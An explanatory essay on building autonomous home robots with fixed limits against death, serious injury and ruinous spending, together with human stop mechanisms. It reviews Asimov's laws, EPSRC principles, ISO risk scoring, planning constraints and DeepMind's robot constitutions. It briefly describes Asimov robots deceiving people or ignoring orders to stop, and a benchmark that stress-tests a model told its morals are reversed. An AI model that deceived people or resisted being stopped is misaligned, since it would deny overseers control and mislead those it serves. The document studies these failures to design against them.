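# Designing autonomous robots that avoid severe harm and can be stopped

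## What the duty asks for and where it came from

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, uses software to choose an action and carries it out without a person steering each movement. Robot vacuum cleaners and driverless cars are examples. A design duty requires a product's maker to build a safeguard into the product rather than rely on users to be careful. For example, car makers must fit brakes, and a warning to drive slowly is not an acceptable substitute.

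Under the proposed design duty, the maker of an autonomous robot should build in limits against severe outcomes, and people should be able to stop the robot when those limits fail. A severe outcome is a death, a serious injury, or a financial commitment that the owner cannot readily bear or undo. The limits are called common-sense constraints because they cover only what almost any adult would see as gravely harmful. They apply even when they conflict with the robot's task or an order from its owner. Lesser mishaps may be a reason to send the robot back to the shop, but the duty does not cover them. *Rules for Robots* (2016), a Conscious Entities blog post about everyday robot behaviour, gives the example of a robot that knocks over the coffee and throws away someone's drafts.

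### The parts of the machine

One example is a wheeled home robot that weighs 60 kg and has one arm and a top speed of 1 m/s. It cooks, tidies and orders groceries with its owner's card.

A robot's owner asks it for an omelette. Cameras and other sensors supply data on where the hob, the pan and the cat are. The planner, the part of the software that chooses what to do next, picks a step such as lifting the pan off the hob. In many recent robots the planner is a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) or a related model that also takes in images. The controller, a separate and much faster piece of software, works out how far each joint of the arm must turn and sends commands to the motors, which supply the force. It compares the arm's measured position with the intended one and corrects the difference many times a second.

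The grocery order goes from the planner over the internet to a shop, without involving the controller or the motors. So a maker who limits the arm's speed and force still hasn't restricted how the robot uses the payment card.

When engineers say that such a machine "decides", they mean only that its software selects one of several actions. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a 2017 European Parliament resolution, defines a robot's autonomy as the ability to make decisions and act on them in the world without outside control. It likewise describes this autonomy as "of a purely technological nature".

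Makers of older robots could rely on simpler protections. A toy robot is too weak to hurt the child who plays with it, and a factory robot often stands in a cage. The World Economic Forum's *How can we ensure robots make the right decisions?* (2014) contrasts these with a robot that works beside people, which may well be powerful enough to injure them if it is powerful enough to be useful. The home robot is in this third group. At top speed it has 30 joules of kinetic energy (half of 60 kg times the square of 1 m/s), about as much as a 3 kg weight that has fallen one metre. A collision would probably only bruise a healthy adult, but it might do worse to a toddler or to a frail person at the top of a staircase. The figure also doesn't include the added danger from the pan of hot oil in the robot's gripper.

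### Why constraints need a stop, and a stop needs constraints

Suppose the maker supplies only constraints. These cover only the dangers that the maker foresaw and that the robot's sensors and software can recognise. The maker may have planned for knives, hot oil and collisions but not for soap. The robot, told to clean, then spreads soapy water over the top stair while someone is still upstairs. Anyone who sees this understands the danger at once and needs a way to stop the robot.

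In *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care*, healthcare professionals expected that a new machine would provoke unexpected behaviour in some of the people in their care, including aggression toward the robot. They stressed the importance of an emergency shut-down mechanism for those moments. Constraints on the robot cannot rule out such behaviour, because it comes from the person.

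If the maker instead supplies only the stop, someone has to be present, notice the danger and act in time. If a person needs one second to see what is happening and hit the button, the robot at top speed has moved a metre, which in a small kitchen may be the whole distance to whoever is at the sink. Nobody is watching at three in the morning when the planner misreads a quantity and orders 400 chickens. A stop also prevents only later actions and can't undo a blow already struck or a payment already made. Some payments can be reversed by other means, but a death can't. The code of conduct in the annex to the European Parliament's resolution treats reversibility, the ability to undo an action or a series of actions, as a necessary condition of control.

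The constraints therefore have to be the main protection against harms that happen fast or can't be undone, while the stop is for slower, visible harms that the maker didn't list. How much safer the two are together than either alone depends on whether they fail independently. To use invented numbers, if the constraints miss one dangerous action in a hundred and a person misses one in ten, both will miss one in a thousand, but only if the misses are independent. That is doubtful, because a dark room can keep both the camera and the owner from seeing a danger, and if the stop signal passes through the same software that enforces the constraints, one fault can disable both.

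### From Asimov's laws to kill switches

People wanted built-in limits on robots before the robots existed. In 1942 the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov set out three laws for the robots in his stories. First, a robot may not injure a human being or, by failing to act, let one come to harm. Second, it must obey human orders, except those that would break the first law. Third, it must protect its own existence, unless doing so conflicts with the first two laws.

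Asimov's stories are largely about how the laws go wrong. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, discusses several of them in The Conversation's *Beyond Asimov*. In "Runaround", the laws act like forces of varying strength, which can settle into an unintended balance that people need ingenuity to break. In "Liar!", a telepathic robot tells people what they want to hear to avoid hurting them, but this hurts them more when the truth comes out. In "The Evitable Conflict", the machines that run the world economy interpret the ban on harm as protecting humanity as a whole. Asimov later made that interpretation a separate law, the "Zeroth Law", under which a robot could potentially harm one person for the good of everyone.

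Under Asimov's ranking, an order to halt gives way to the ban on harm, as any order does, and that ban includes harm through inaction. A robot that calculated that someone would come to harm without its help would therefore have to ignore a person telling it to stop. The design duty leaves out the inaction clause (the home robot need not rescue anyone) and does not make stopping depend on the robot's own assessment of the situation.

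Some computer scientists treated the ban on harm as an engineering problem, and Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni gave it a formal version in 1994. Policy instead moved the rules from the robot to the people around it. In 2009 Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three laws of responsible robotics, which appear in Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics*. Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and machine meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. They also allowed a robot to protect itself only where this provides for a smooth transfer of control, which partly meets the need for a way to stop it.

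The best-known statement of this approach came a year later from a retreat held by two British funding bodies, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities. The participants came from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. They wrote five principles, put them online in 2011 and published them formally in 2017 (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, *Principles of robotics*). The group set aside Asimov's laws as "fictional devices". They argued that a robot can't know all the ways a person might come to harm, that it can't follow every order when people themselves get confused about what instructions mean, and that the stories were full of loopholes. Their main objection was that the laws bind robots, when humans design and use robots and so must be the subjects of any law.

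The five principles, in short:

- Nobody should design a robot solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except in the interests of national security.
- Humans are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy law.
- Robots are products, and their makers should use design processes that assure safety and security.
- Makers should not use the illusion of emotions and intent to exploit vulnerable users.
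- It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

*The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (Bryson, 2016) explains that the group meant the first three principles as corrections of Asimov's laws. A robot is not a responsible party, so it cannot kill in the sense that a person can, but people can refrain from building tools for killing. The group also replaced self-protection with the basic soundness of the product. Bryson holds that a robot's maker has exactly as much responsibility for its working to specification as the maker of a car or a power tool. She writes that the group met because the research council feared the British public would reject robotics as it had rejected genetically modified food.

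The principles establish who bears the duty but include little about what a robot must be unable to do. Boden and colleagues mention off-switches once, in brackets, in a passage about the privacy of a patient whose care robot collects data around the clock. They mention money when warning that a manufacturer might unfairly increase a family's costs by claiming that a beloved companion robot has needs, but they don't discuss a robot that spends too much through a planning error. They mention stopping a dangerous robot only as one reason for keeping a register of responsible persons, which is not much help to someone in immediate danger.

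The European Parliament's resolution, adopted on 16 February 2017, is more definite about the stop. Members wrote that Asimov's laws must be regarded as directed at designers, producers and operators, "since those laws cannot be converted into machine code". They considered it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times. In a model "licence for designers" in the annex, they told designers to integrate "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", consistent with reasonable design objectives. The qualification is a loose one, since a maker could argue that a prominent red button spoils the design. The accompanying code of conduct was voluntary, and the resolution as a whole was a request to the European Commission to propose legislation. It bound no maker. (The EU has since adopted a regulation that requires manufacturers to assess the risks of machinery across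 its varying levels of autonomy, according to *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*.)

The European Parliament also went further than the EPSRC group on money. Members noted that some machines choose their counterparts, negotiate terms and conclude contracts, and that the traditional rules of contractual liability do not fit them. The home robot with its grocery account is a small example. Members called for new liability rules but not for a limit on what the machine could spend. Neither they nor the EPSRC group listed death, serious injury and ruinous spending together as outcomes to design against.

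The remark about machine code is now dated. *Emergent Alignment* (2026) puts the Zeroth Law and the other three laws into a prompt in plain English, without translating them into code, and has a language model classify an answer to a question as "ethical", "neutral" or "non-ethical". But the model is judging text, and judging the path of a robot's arm through a kitchen is a different task. The "neutral" label also suits a robot poorly, because it covers answers that may be ambiguous, while a component that checks a proposed movement has to either allow it or block it.

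### Whether the robot must learn morals

The EPSRC group treated robots as tools, "albeit very special tools", and left good conduct to humans. Kuipers's *Beyond Asimov* places this view at one extreme and the fear of all-powerful superintelligent robots at the other, and argues for a middle ground in which robots learn how to behave, as children do. If robots take part in society, they will need to follow its moral rules much as people do, including the unwritten ones. He thinks no simple fixed set of rules is adequate, so a robot must learn from feedback, which requires it to be able to explain its choices and take in criticism of them. People will come to trust robots slowly, through experience, and until they do, they should be very cautious about how much power they hand over.

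Kuipers and the EPSRC group disagree mainly about what has to be built into the robot, and less about blame. Kuipers holds that only competent adult humans can take full responsibility for their actions, but that people still expect good behaviour from children, animals and corporations, and should expect it from robots too.

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* argues, against proposals of this type, that plenty of ordinary products can hurt people and the answer has always been a safety feature or a limit on where people use them. Lift doors have a sensor, lawn mowers have a blade guard, and people keep chainsaws out of nurseries. None of these products needs moral competence. This is a good argument for products like lift doors, which can hurt someone in only one place and in more or less one way. But the home robot handles a knife, a kettle and a payment card in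 the same day. Its maker can't bolt a guard over the dangerous part, because that part changes with the task. Some of the robot's safeguards must therefore be defined by the outcomes they prevent, which requires software that can recognise when such an outcome is near.

Kuipers is arguably right about most everyday conduct. A robot could learn from correction whether to interrupt a conversation or throw out an old newspaper. His method works less well for severe outcomes, because the robot would have to make severe mistakes before it could learn from them. Kuipers allows that some situations, such as a child running into traffic, leave no time for deliberation, and that simple rules can give an automatic response there. He expects experience to improve those rules later. The design duty is stricter, since it requires the limits against death, serious injury and ruinous spending to be in place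 before the robot enters its first home.

Kuipers's own example from finance supports the stricter version. Automated trading systems reacted to unusual stock market conditions, set off a feedback cycle and produced a "flash crash" that cost billions of dollars. He observes that these computers have little or no understanding of the difference between losing dollars and losing lives. A fixed limit on what a program may commit does not depend on that understanding.

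The European Parliament took a position somewhere between the two camps. Its members wrote in a resolution that the more autonomous robots are, the less they can be considered simple tools in the hands of others, and they asked the Commission to look into a future status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated ones. More than 150 experts in robotics, law, medicine and ethics objected in an open letter, as Alice Cuddy reported for Euronews in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU* (2018). From the EPSRC side, the worry is that a robot that counts as a person might take the blame in place of its manufacturer. But Parliament stated in the same resolution that, at least for now, responsibility must lie with a human.

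The tool view also has a gap, which Boddington (2016) points out in *EPSRC principles of robotics*. If humans are responsible and robots are not, then every robot that takes over a person's job replaces a responsible agent with a machine that isn't one. A human cook looks down before carrying hot oil across a room with a toddler in it. If a robot replaces her, nobody in the kitchen has the job of looking down, even if a register names the robot's maker. The maker can supply some of that care beforehand by building a robot that will not carry the pan over the child.

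## Deciding which outcomes the robot must never cause

Designers can prevent a robot from carrying hot oil over a child only if one of them has thought of that danger. Machinery engineers identify such dangers through risk assessment. The main standard for it is ISO 12100, whose current edition dates from 2010. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is revising it, and BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026) is the British version of the third draft, published in July.

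The first draft of ISO's revised *Safety of machinery* (2024) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The definition of harm excludes financial loss and damage to pets, property and the environment. However, according to a note, the same process works for other types of risk, so a maker can apply it to financial loss. The draft also has designers consider how a machine's behaviour may change when it uses artificial intelligence.

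### Scoring a knife, hot oil and a fall

The team starts with what the robot can do and who will be near it. The home robot can drive, lift, cut, heat and make payments. Its owner, visitors, a toddler and a cat may all be in the kitchen. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), the Indian edition of ISO's practical guide to the method, also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning use the designer didn't intend but could have predicted. For example, the toddler may ride on the robot's base, or a parent may leave the robot to mind the child.

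Next the team lists the hazards. It can work top-down, from an injury back to its possible causes, or bottom-up, from each hazard to the injuries it could cause. According to the guide, the bottom-up approach can be more thorough but can take too long, while teams that work top-down tend to trust their checklist too much. A maker concerned with severe outcomes should probably do some of both. For example, a team is more likely to think of soap on a stair if it asks what could cause a fatal fall than if it only goes through the robot's parts.

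One of the guide's tools then scores each hazard on four scales:

- Severity runs from 1, for a bruise or scratch that needs only first aid, to 4, for a permanent injury that makes it very difficult or impossible to go on working. Death has to go under 4 as well.
- Exposure runs from 2, for less than once a year, to 5, for at least once a day. Designers may take off one level if each exposure lasts under ten minutes, unless it recurs at least hourly.
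- Event probability runs from 1, for negligible, to 5, for very high.
- Avoidance is 1 if the person will probably be able to avoid the harm, 3 if this is possible and 5 if it is impossible.

A hazard's "class" is the sum of its scores for exposure, event probability and avoidance. A chart converts severity and class into a low, medium or high risk. A team might score three hazards of the home robot as follows.

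| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Event probability | Avoidance | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried knife stabs the owner | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| Hot oil spills on a toddler | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Robot topples onto a toddler | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

The robot carries a knife every day but only briefly, so the exposure score drops from 5 to 4. An accident is possible because the owner might turn round into the blade. Another tool in the guide treats avoidance as possible only if the moving part is slower than 0.25 m/s and the person knows the risk and can react, but the home robot's top speed is 1 m/s.

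The robot fries food about twice a week, so the oil gets a lower exposure score. The toddler plays near the robot all day, so exposure to a fall stays at 5, although a robot with a wide base should rarely tip over. If the robot's centre of mass is half a metre above the floor, a fall releases about 300 joules (60 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.5 m), ten times its kinetic energy at top speed.

Under the guide, the team first tries to remove a hazard, then to guard against it, and only then to warn people. For example, a robot may not need a knife if it buys vegetables already chopped. If it does need one, slowing to below 0.25 m/s while carrying it lowers the avoidance score to 3 and the class to 10 for the owner, but not for a toddler, who doesn't understand the danger at any speed. Guards and sensors mostly reduce exposure or the chance of an accident. They do little to reduce severity, which depends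 more on speed, force and height. Moving the battery to the bottom of the robot could lower the centre of mass to 20 cm and cut the energy of a fall to about 120 joules. The team scores the robot again after each change, because a safeguard can introduce another hazard.

These scores are rough. The guide warns that different teams may reach different results and that numbers can give a false impression of accuracy. A maker should also choose the constraints by severity, not by the overall risk level. In the guide's example of a risk matrix, a very likely injury that needs more than first aid is a high risk, an unlikely death is a medium risk and a remote chance of death is a low one. This ranking may help a team decide what to fix first, but a list of outcomes the robot must never cause has to include death even when it is improbable. The probability of each outcome should then determine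 how much its safeguards have to reduce the risk.

Designers also need to limit the severity they consider, since almost anything can kill. The guide gives the example of a cut that becomes septic. If designers considered the worst conceivable result, the robot couldn't be allowed to do even simple tasks such as opening a letter, so they usually consider the worst credible result instead.

### How an injury becomes a number

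The guide's scales define serious injury differently. On one, a wound that needs stitches is serious. On the scale in the table above, it would probably score only 2 out of 4, because it needs professional treatment but normally heals. Several definitions also depend on whether the person can return to work, which doesn't suit a toddler or a pensioner. For a home robot, a better definition might be an injury that normally leaves lasting damage or keeps someone from their usual activities for weeks, which would include a broken hip but not a stitched finger.

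The robot's controller can measure speed and, with suitable sensors, force, but it can't measure lasting damage. In 2016, ISO published limits on force and pressure for collaborative robots, which are industrial robots that work beside people without a cage, in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The 2025 revision of ISO's industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, incorporated the requirements for collaborative robots, according to The Robot Report. The revision also sets lighter control requirements for a separate class of very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

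According to Inmotion's *Collaborative Robot Safety Standards*, a vendor's guide, the limits set a maximum force and pressure for each of 29 body regions. They are higher for a brief impact, because the person can recoil, and much lower when the robot traps part of the body against a fixed surface. Each region also has a spring constant, a measure of its stiffness, and the company that installs the robot has to measure the real forces with equipment that matches that stiffness.

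The spring constant can be used to turn a force limit into a speed limit. A spring of stiffness *k* that reaches a force *F* has absorbed *F*²/(2*k*) of energy. With invented round figures of 200 newtons for the limit and 50,000 newtons per metre for the stiffness, the body part can absorb 0.4 joules before the force exceeds the limit. The home robot has 30 joules of kinetic energy at top speed. If the robot pins someone's forearm against a wall and nothing else gives way, it must be moving at no more than about 0.12 m/s (the square root of 2 × 0.4/60) to stay within the limit. Padding would allow a higher speed. The controller must also limit the motors' force, or they will keep pushing after the impact.

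These limits are set at the onset of pain, because pain makes people pull away before they are injured. This makes them cautious as a test for serious injury. A robot that exceeds one may hurt someone without injuring them, and applying the limits everywhere will make the robot slow. The limits still don't cover every hazard. Hot oil burns without any force. A push of 100 newtons spread over a 50 cm² palm is only 2 newtons per cm², but through a blade touching 0.1 cm² it is 1,000. The maker needs to prevent any contact with knives or hot oil. The standard covers industrial robots, and ISO's *Robotics* (2025) excludes medical uses and personal healthcare, so a home robot's maker shouldn't assume that limits for factory workers suit a toddler or a frail 85-year-old.

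### When a purchase becomes ruinous

There is no comparable table for financial harm. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) includes it among the harms a robot's software should recognise, but gives no threshold. A maker could judge a financial commitment by its size, its duration and whether the owner can reverse it.

How severe a financial loss is depends on what the owner can pay without borrowing or selling something essential. An order of 400 chickens at €8 each costs €3,200. That would annoy a household with €40,000 in savings, but a household with €1,500 may miss the rent.

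The test of duration counts every payment the owner will owe, not just the next one. A subscription at €90 a month for three years costs €3,240, slightly more than the chickens. A commitment with no maximum, such as an unlimited guarantee of another person's loan, should fail the test for any owner.

To account for reversibility, the maker subtracts from the loss only what the owner can certainly still get back when they are likely to notice. If the robot orders the chickens at three in the morning and the shop allows free cancellation until six, an owner who wakes at seven gets nothing back.

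A commitment is ruinous if the total owed, minus what the owner can recover in time, is more than the owner can afford. Buying a cup of coffee is irreversible, but the owner can afford it, so the robot may buy one. The robot should apply the test to a running total, because forty orders of €80 add up to €3,200. The maker doesn't know each owner's finances, so the owner should set the limit, with a low default for those who don't.

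### Inaction, risky choices and smaller harms

The design duty leaves out Asimov's ban on harm through inaction. Hutler and colleagues similarly give more weight to a healthcare robot's duty not to cause harm than to its duty to prevent it. But they point out that once a robot has begun a task, failing to finish it can itself cause harm. If a robot assisting in surgery leaves a sponge in the patient, it has caused the infection that follows. The home robot could cause harm in the same way by lighting the hob and then abandoning the pan. The constraints should therefore cover dangers the robot has created, even if the injury comes after it has stopped moving.

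The Conversation's *Asimov's laws won't stop robots harming humans* gives the harder case of a care robot that may need to catch an old person who falls. If the maker sold the robot as a walking support, the person was leaning on it because supporting them is its task, so letting go is something the robot does to them. The home robot was only cooking, so its duty doesn't include catching someone, though being able to phone for help would be a useful feature.

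In Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines* (2017), Tom Sorell, a philosopher who took part in the EPSRC retreat, discusses an older person who wants to take a steep walk. She may reasonably prefer the risk of a fall to constant monitoring. Sorell argues that robots and relatives should respect a competent adult's decision, and not tell other people about it, so long as only minor injury results.

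The condition about minor injury is hard to apply because nobody knows before the walk whether a fall would mean a bruise or a broken hip. It seems easier to ask who would cause the harm. The walk is her own action, and a robot that stays out of her way hasn't caused her fall, however bad it is. Hutler and colleagues also suggest that a robot may not be responsible for harm resulting from a competent adult's risky behaviour. But if she asks the robot to tow her up the path, it could help cause a fall, because its motors would be pulling her.

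Sometimes a small harm prevents a larger one. Hutler and colleagues give the example of a surgical robot, which must treat the incision as acceptable but a nicked artery as a harm. In the kitchen, the robot might push a toddler away from a falling pan and bruise her. A ban on severe harm allows this push, which a ban on all harm would forbid.

The constraints forbid the smaller harm when it is itself severe, such as a broken arm that prevents a death. That may be wrong in a real emergency, but it is worth accepting because the robot will make mistakes about what counts as an emergency. Suppose one home in a thousand has such an emergency each year, while the software wrongly detects one in every home each year. Robots that acted on every detection would break about a thousand arms for each life they saved. This argument would weaken if detection became much more reliable.

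### Why the limits cover only severe harm

A robot that had to prevent all harm might refuse to bring its owner butter, wine or a ladder. That would be paternalistic because it would override a competent adult's choice for their own good. Limits on severe harm are easier to justify because almost everyone would agree to them in advance. They also preserve people's ability to make later choices, which death, serious injury and financial ruin take away, and they protect children and visitors, who never chose to live with the robot.

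Still, some people choose severe risks. Climbers risk their lives, and founders put their savings into a business. A maker can reply that the constraints restrict only the robot, so the owner can still act without it. That is a good reply to someone who can climb the ladder themselves, but a poor one to someone who bought the robot because they can't, since they have no way to do the task if it refuses. Sorell's point that assistive robots should help older people live by their own choices matters most for owners who depend on the robot in this way. It is a reason to keep the physical constraints narrow and to leave the owner another way to make a large purchase.

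Another objection is that severity depends on context. Hutler and colleagues themselves hold that how dangerous an object is depends on how vulnerable a particular person is to it. A robot vacuum that bumps someone's toe does no real harm, but a cleaning robot in a shop that knocks away an elderly customer's cane may injure her seriously. If severity varies in this way, the robot seems to need the kind of fine judgment that simple constraints were supposed to avoid.

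I think this would be a decisive objection to a fixed list of forbidden actions, but it is less of a problem for a list of forbidden outcomes. A broken hip is serious whether or not the person is frail, but a robot can more easily break a frail person's hip. The maker can design the robot to treat everyone nearby as if they were as frail as anyone likely to be in the home, but it will then also move slowly around healthy adults. Hutler and colleagues are developing software to recognise individual people's vulnerabilities, which might let the robot move faster around healthy adults, but their article is theoretical and reports no tests.

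### Robots built to kill

A robot built as a weapon can't have a general constraint against killing. The EPSRC principles allow such robots only in the interests of national security. Boden and colleagues acknowledged that this restriction limits the commercial uses of robots, but thought it essential if people are to accept robots as safe in civil society. They also removed a phrase that would have let makers or owners give a robot a "self defence" capability, so a civilian robot shouldn't carry a taser to deter thieves. Robohub's *The 5 Laws of Robotics* would allow a possibly wider exception, for first responders as well as defence forces.

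A weapon with no constraint against killing depends more heavily on people being able to stop it. The US Department of Defense adopted ethical principles for artificial intelligence in February 2020. One of them requires the department to design systems so that people can disengage or deactivate them if they show unintended behaviour. This requirement could protect bystanders from a malfunctioning weapon, but it doesn't restrict whom the military may intend to kill.

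## Writing a constraint against harm that a machine can apply

A planner can use a ban on severe outcomes only if it can work out, before each step, whether that step could cause one. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, divided this problem into four questions. How should a designer define harm? How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an impractical amount of computing? What should the agent do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm? And when should it prevent a person from harming herself? They gave technical answers to the first three and sketched an answer to the fourth.

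### Checking a plan against conditions

The planner starts from a goal and adds actions until the plan reaches it. Each action has a description of what it changes. The designer adds two kinds of condition. If a "dont-disturb" condition is true at the start, no action in the plan may make it false. A "restore" condition may become false while the agent works, but it must be true again at the end unless the goal requires otherwise.

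In symbols, let W₀ be the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after action number j. A plan of n actions satisfies dont-disturb(C) when, for every j from 1 to n,

if C is true in W₀, then C is true in Wⱼ.

For restore(C), only the final world Wₙ matters. The test applies separately to each object that C covers. If the condition is that a colleague's files stay private and one of them is already public, the agent doesn't have to hide that one, but it must not expose any others. The agent is responsible only for changes it makes, which fits a duty that doesn't include rescue. Dont-disturb conditions therefore can never contradict each other, since an agent that changes nothing breaks none of them.

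In Weld and Etzioni's example, a software agent is told to free up disk space. The dont-disturb condition is that every file either exists on the disk or is backed up on tape.

1. The planner considers deleting a file called paper.tex. The effect is that the file no longer exists on the disk.
2. It compares this effect with the condition. After the deletion, the condition holds only if the tape has a copy, and it doesn't.
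3. The planner tries four repairs. It could ignore the problem if the file had already been missing at the start ("disavow"), but the file is there. If the deletion removed the file only in some circumstances, the planner could make sure that those didn't arise ("confront"), but deletion always removes the file. It can add a step that keeps the condition true, such as copying the file to tape first ("evade"). Or it can drop the deletion and look for another way to free space ("refuse").
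4. With a tape drive available, the finished plan is to copy the file and then delete it. If there is no tape drive and no other way to free space, the agent must turn down the order.

The comparison takes little computation. Its running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the conditions, so ten effects and fifty simple conditions need about 500 comparisons.

The planner must satisfy a dont-disturb condition even if that prevents it from reaching the goal, but it drops any restore condition it can't meet while still reaching the goal. A restore condition is therefore enough for an open drawer but not for a lit hob. For the hob, the maker of the home robot would need a dont-disturb condition, for example that the hob is off or the robot is beside it. The robot can then light the hob and cook, but any plan to walk away has to include turning it off first.

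Weld and Etzioni had a weaker answer to the fourth question. They suggested extending the conditions to other people's actions, but expected users to find such a vigilant agent extremely annoying. It might also neglect its work to keep looking for dangers. They also had no efficient method for limiting waste. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, for example, and to find the plan that breaks the fewest, an agent may have to examine every possible plan.

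### Where a list of harms runs out

The method assumes that the agent knows everything relevant about the world at the start, that nothing else changes the world while it acts, and that each action has completely predictable effects. These assumptions are tolerable for a tidy computer with one user, but they can fail in a kitchen, where a toddler might walk into the robot's path after the planner has approved the plan.

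A more basic difficulty is that each action's description has to include everything the action changes. If the maker forbids the robot to cause a fall on the stairs, the planner will avoid leaving soapy water there only if someone has written that mopping a stair makes it slippery and that people fall on slippery stairs. Forbidding outcomes instead of actions keeps the list of harms short, but the maker still has to list the ways ordinary actions lead to those harms, and nobody can complete that list for a home.

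Weld and Etzioni considered two alternatives. The first was to give every state of the world a numerical score, which would let the agent weigh harms against benefits, but in the worst case the agent would have to compare all possible plans. The second was to have the agent prove logically that an action is harmless before taking it, which would be elegant but take far too long. They called their paper a "call to arms" and ended it with open questions. They thought the most important was how to drop the assumptions that the world is static and that the agent has complete information.

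### Refusing an order

Some of the missing information concerns the person giving the order. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Need to Be Able to Say "No"*, Matthias Scheutz, whose laboratory develops robot control software, describes someone telling a kitchen robot, which is standing behind a human chef, to lift a knife and walk forward. Each action is harmless alone, but together they would stab the chef, and the robot can avoid this by refusing either one. He also describes a child who pretends to play catch with a robot in front of an open window, then ducks so that the ball goes outside. The ball may land in the yard, or it may make a driver swerve.

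In 2015 Gordon Briggs and Scheutz described a series of checks for a robot to run before it obeys. The robot checks whether it knows how to do the task, whether it is physically able to, whether it can do the task now given its other goals, whether its relationship to the speaker obliges it to obey, and whether the task would break a rule. A robot that records which check failed can give the person a reason, and the person may be able to fix the problem. In one demonstration, a small humanoid refused to walk off the edge of a table until someone promised to catch it. Relying on that promise was sensible because only the robot was at risk, but a home robot shouldn't swing a pan of oil around on an unverified claim that the toddler has left the room.

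The last check is the hardest. Scheutz's robot has a general rule that allows it to refuse any action that could possibly cause harm. This rule is too weak for the design duty because it permits the robot to refuse but doesn't require it to. It is also too broad, because almost any action could possibly cause harm, including making the omelette. The maker would have to replace it with a requirement to refuse when a severe outcome is likely enough, which again depends on predicting what an action will do. The checks should also apply only to orders to act, never to orders to stop.

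### Protecting people's options

In 2017 Christoph Salge and Daniel Polani proposed another approach, which does not need the list. They argued that robots could preserve people's "empowerment", meaning how much a person can influence what happens to them next. Formally, it is the most information that a person's actions can carry into their later situation. If each action has only one possible result, this is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the person can reach in a given time.

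Suppose a woman in the kitchen could reach eight situations in the next minute, by going to the sink, the hall and so on. Her empowerment is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the robot blocks the doorway and cuts the eight to four, her empowerment falls to 2 bits. If the robot kills her, only one situation is left, and her empowerment is log₂ 1, or 0. A broken hip or the loss of her savings would lower the figure for months, provided the calculation extends that far ahead and includes what money lets her do. One quantity could therefore cover all three severe outcomes, even when they happen in ways that nobody listed.

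But empowerment treats all options alike, so it may fall as much when the robot blocks a cupboard as when it blocks the only way out of a fire. A stair gate lowers a toddler's empowerment today but protects it next year, so whether the gate counts as harm depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Empowerment gives the robot a definition of harm, but to foresee harm the robot would also need a model of what each person can do. Soap on the stair lowers the calculated empowerment only if that model predicts the fall. Empowerment might work best as an alarm for sudden, large losses, alongside other constraints.

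### Rules in plain English

Language models can make up for the missing descriptions. They learn from huge amounts of text that wet stairs are slippery and that oil burns, so nobody has to write this down for each action. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind used such models to write sets of rules for robots, called constitutions, and to apply them. The robot's software gives a vision-language model (a language model that also takes in images) the whole constitution, followed by a request to check whether an instruction breaks any of the rules.

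The researchers generated most of the rules from pictures of ordinary rooms, taken by robots and by people with head-mounted cameras. A model proposed a change that would make a scene dangerous, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator made the change. The model then wrote good, bad and neutral instructions for the new scene, together with rules that would prevent the bad ones. One of these rules was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being."

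This produces thousands of overlapping rules. To merge them, a model goes through the list and adds a rule to the constitution only if nothing there already covers it and it creates no ethical conflict. To revise a rule, a model generates a situation in which following it would have a bad result, writes an amendment for that situation, and repeats the process until it finds no more such situations. For example, Asimov's first law would stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery, because surgery injures the patient. The amendment requires the robot to minimise harm instead. People can then review and change the text.

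That amendment should worry a maker working under the design duty. "Minimise harm" is a better rule for a surgical robot, but it would allow a home robot to break someone's arm, which the constraints forbid even in an apparent emergency. A maker could let the process revise rules about lesser harms but not those against death, serious injury and ruinous spending.

Sermanet and colleagues argue that a written constitution is useful even if a model has enough common sense to write the rules itself. Models differ in what they have learned, and the small, fast ones that suit robots may have learned too little about safety. A constitution gives them all the same standard. People can also read and correct it, and a robot can cite the rule behind a refusal. In one example, a model cited a rule about fire hazards as the reason not to leave a kitchen with the stove on, and proposed turning off the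 stove first.

### What the constitutions achieved

To test the constitutions, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of scenes and instructions with human judgments of whether each instruction is undesirable. The scenes came from the altered pictures, reports of real injuries at about 100 US hospitals, and ethical dilemmas, partly from science fiction. The score is the percentage of instructions that the model classifies the same way people did.

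The researchers ran each constitution in two modes. In the normal mode, the model applied the rules. In the adversary mode, they told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey its constitution. They did this to find out how much protection the constitution gives when the model is unreliable. These are some of the results for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024.

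| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, ten rounds of amendment | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% |
| Short appeal to what a good person would do, one round | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, two rounds | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% |
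| 128 generated rules, ten rounds | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% |

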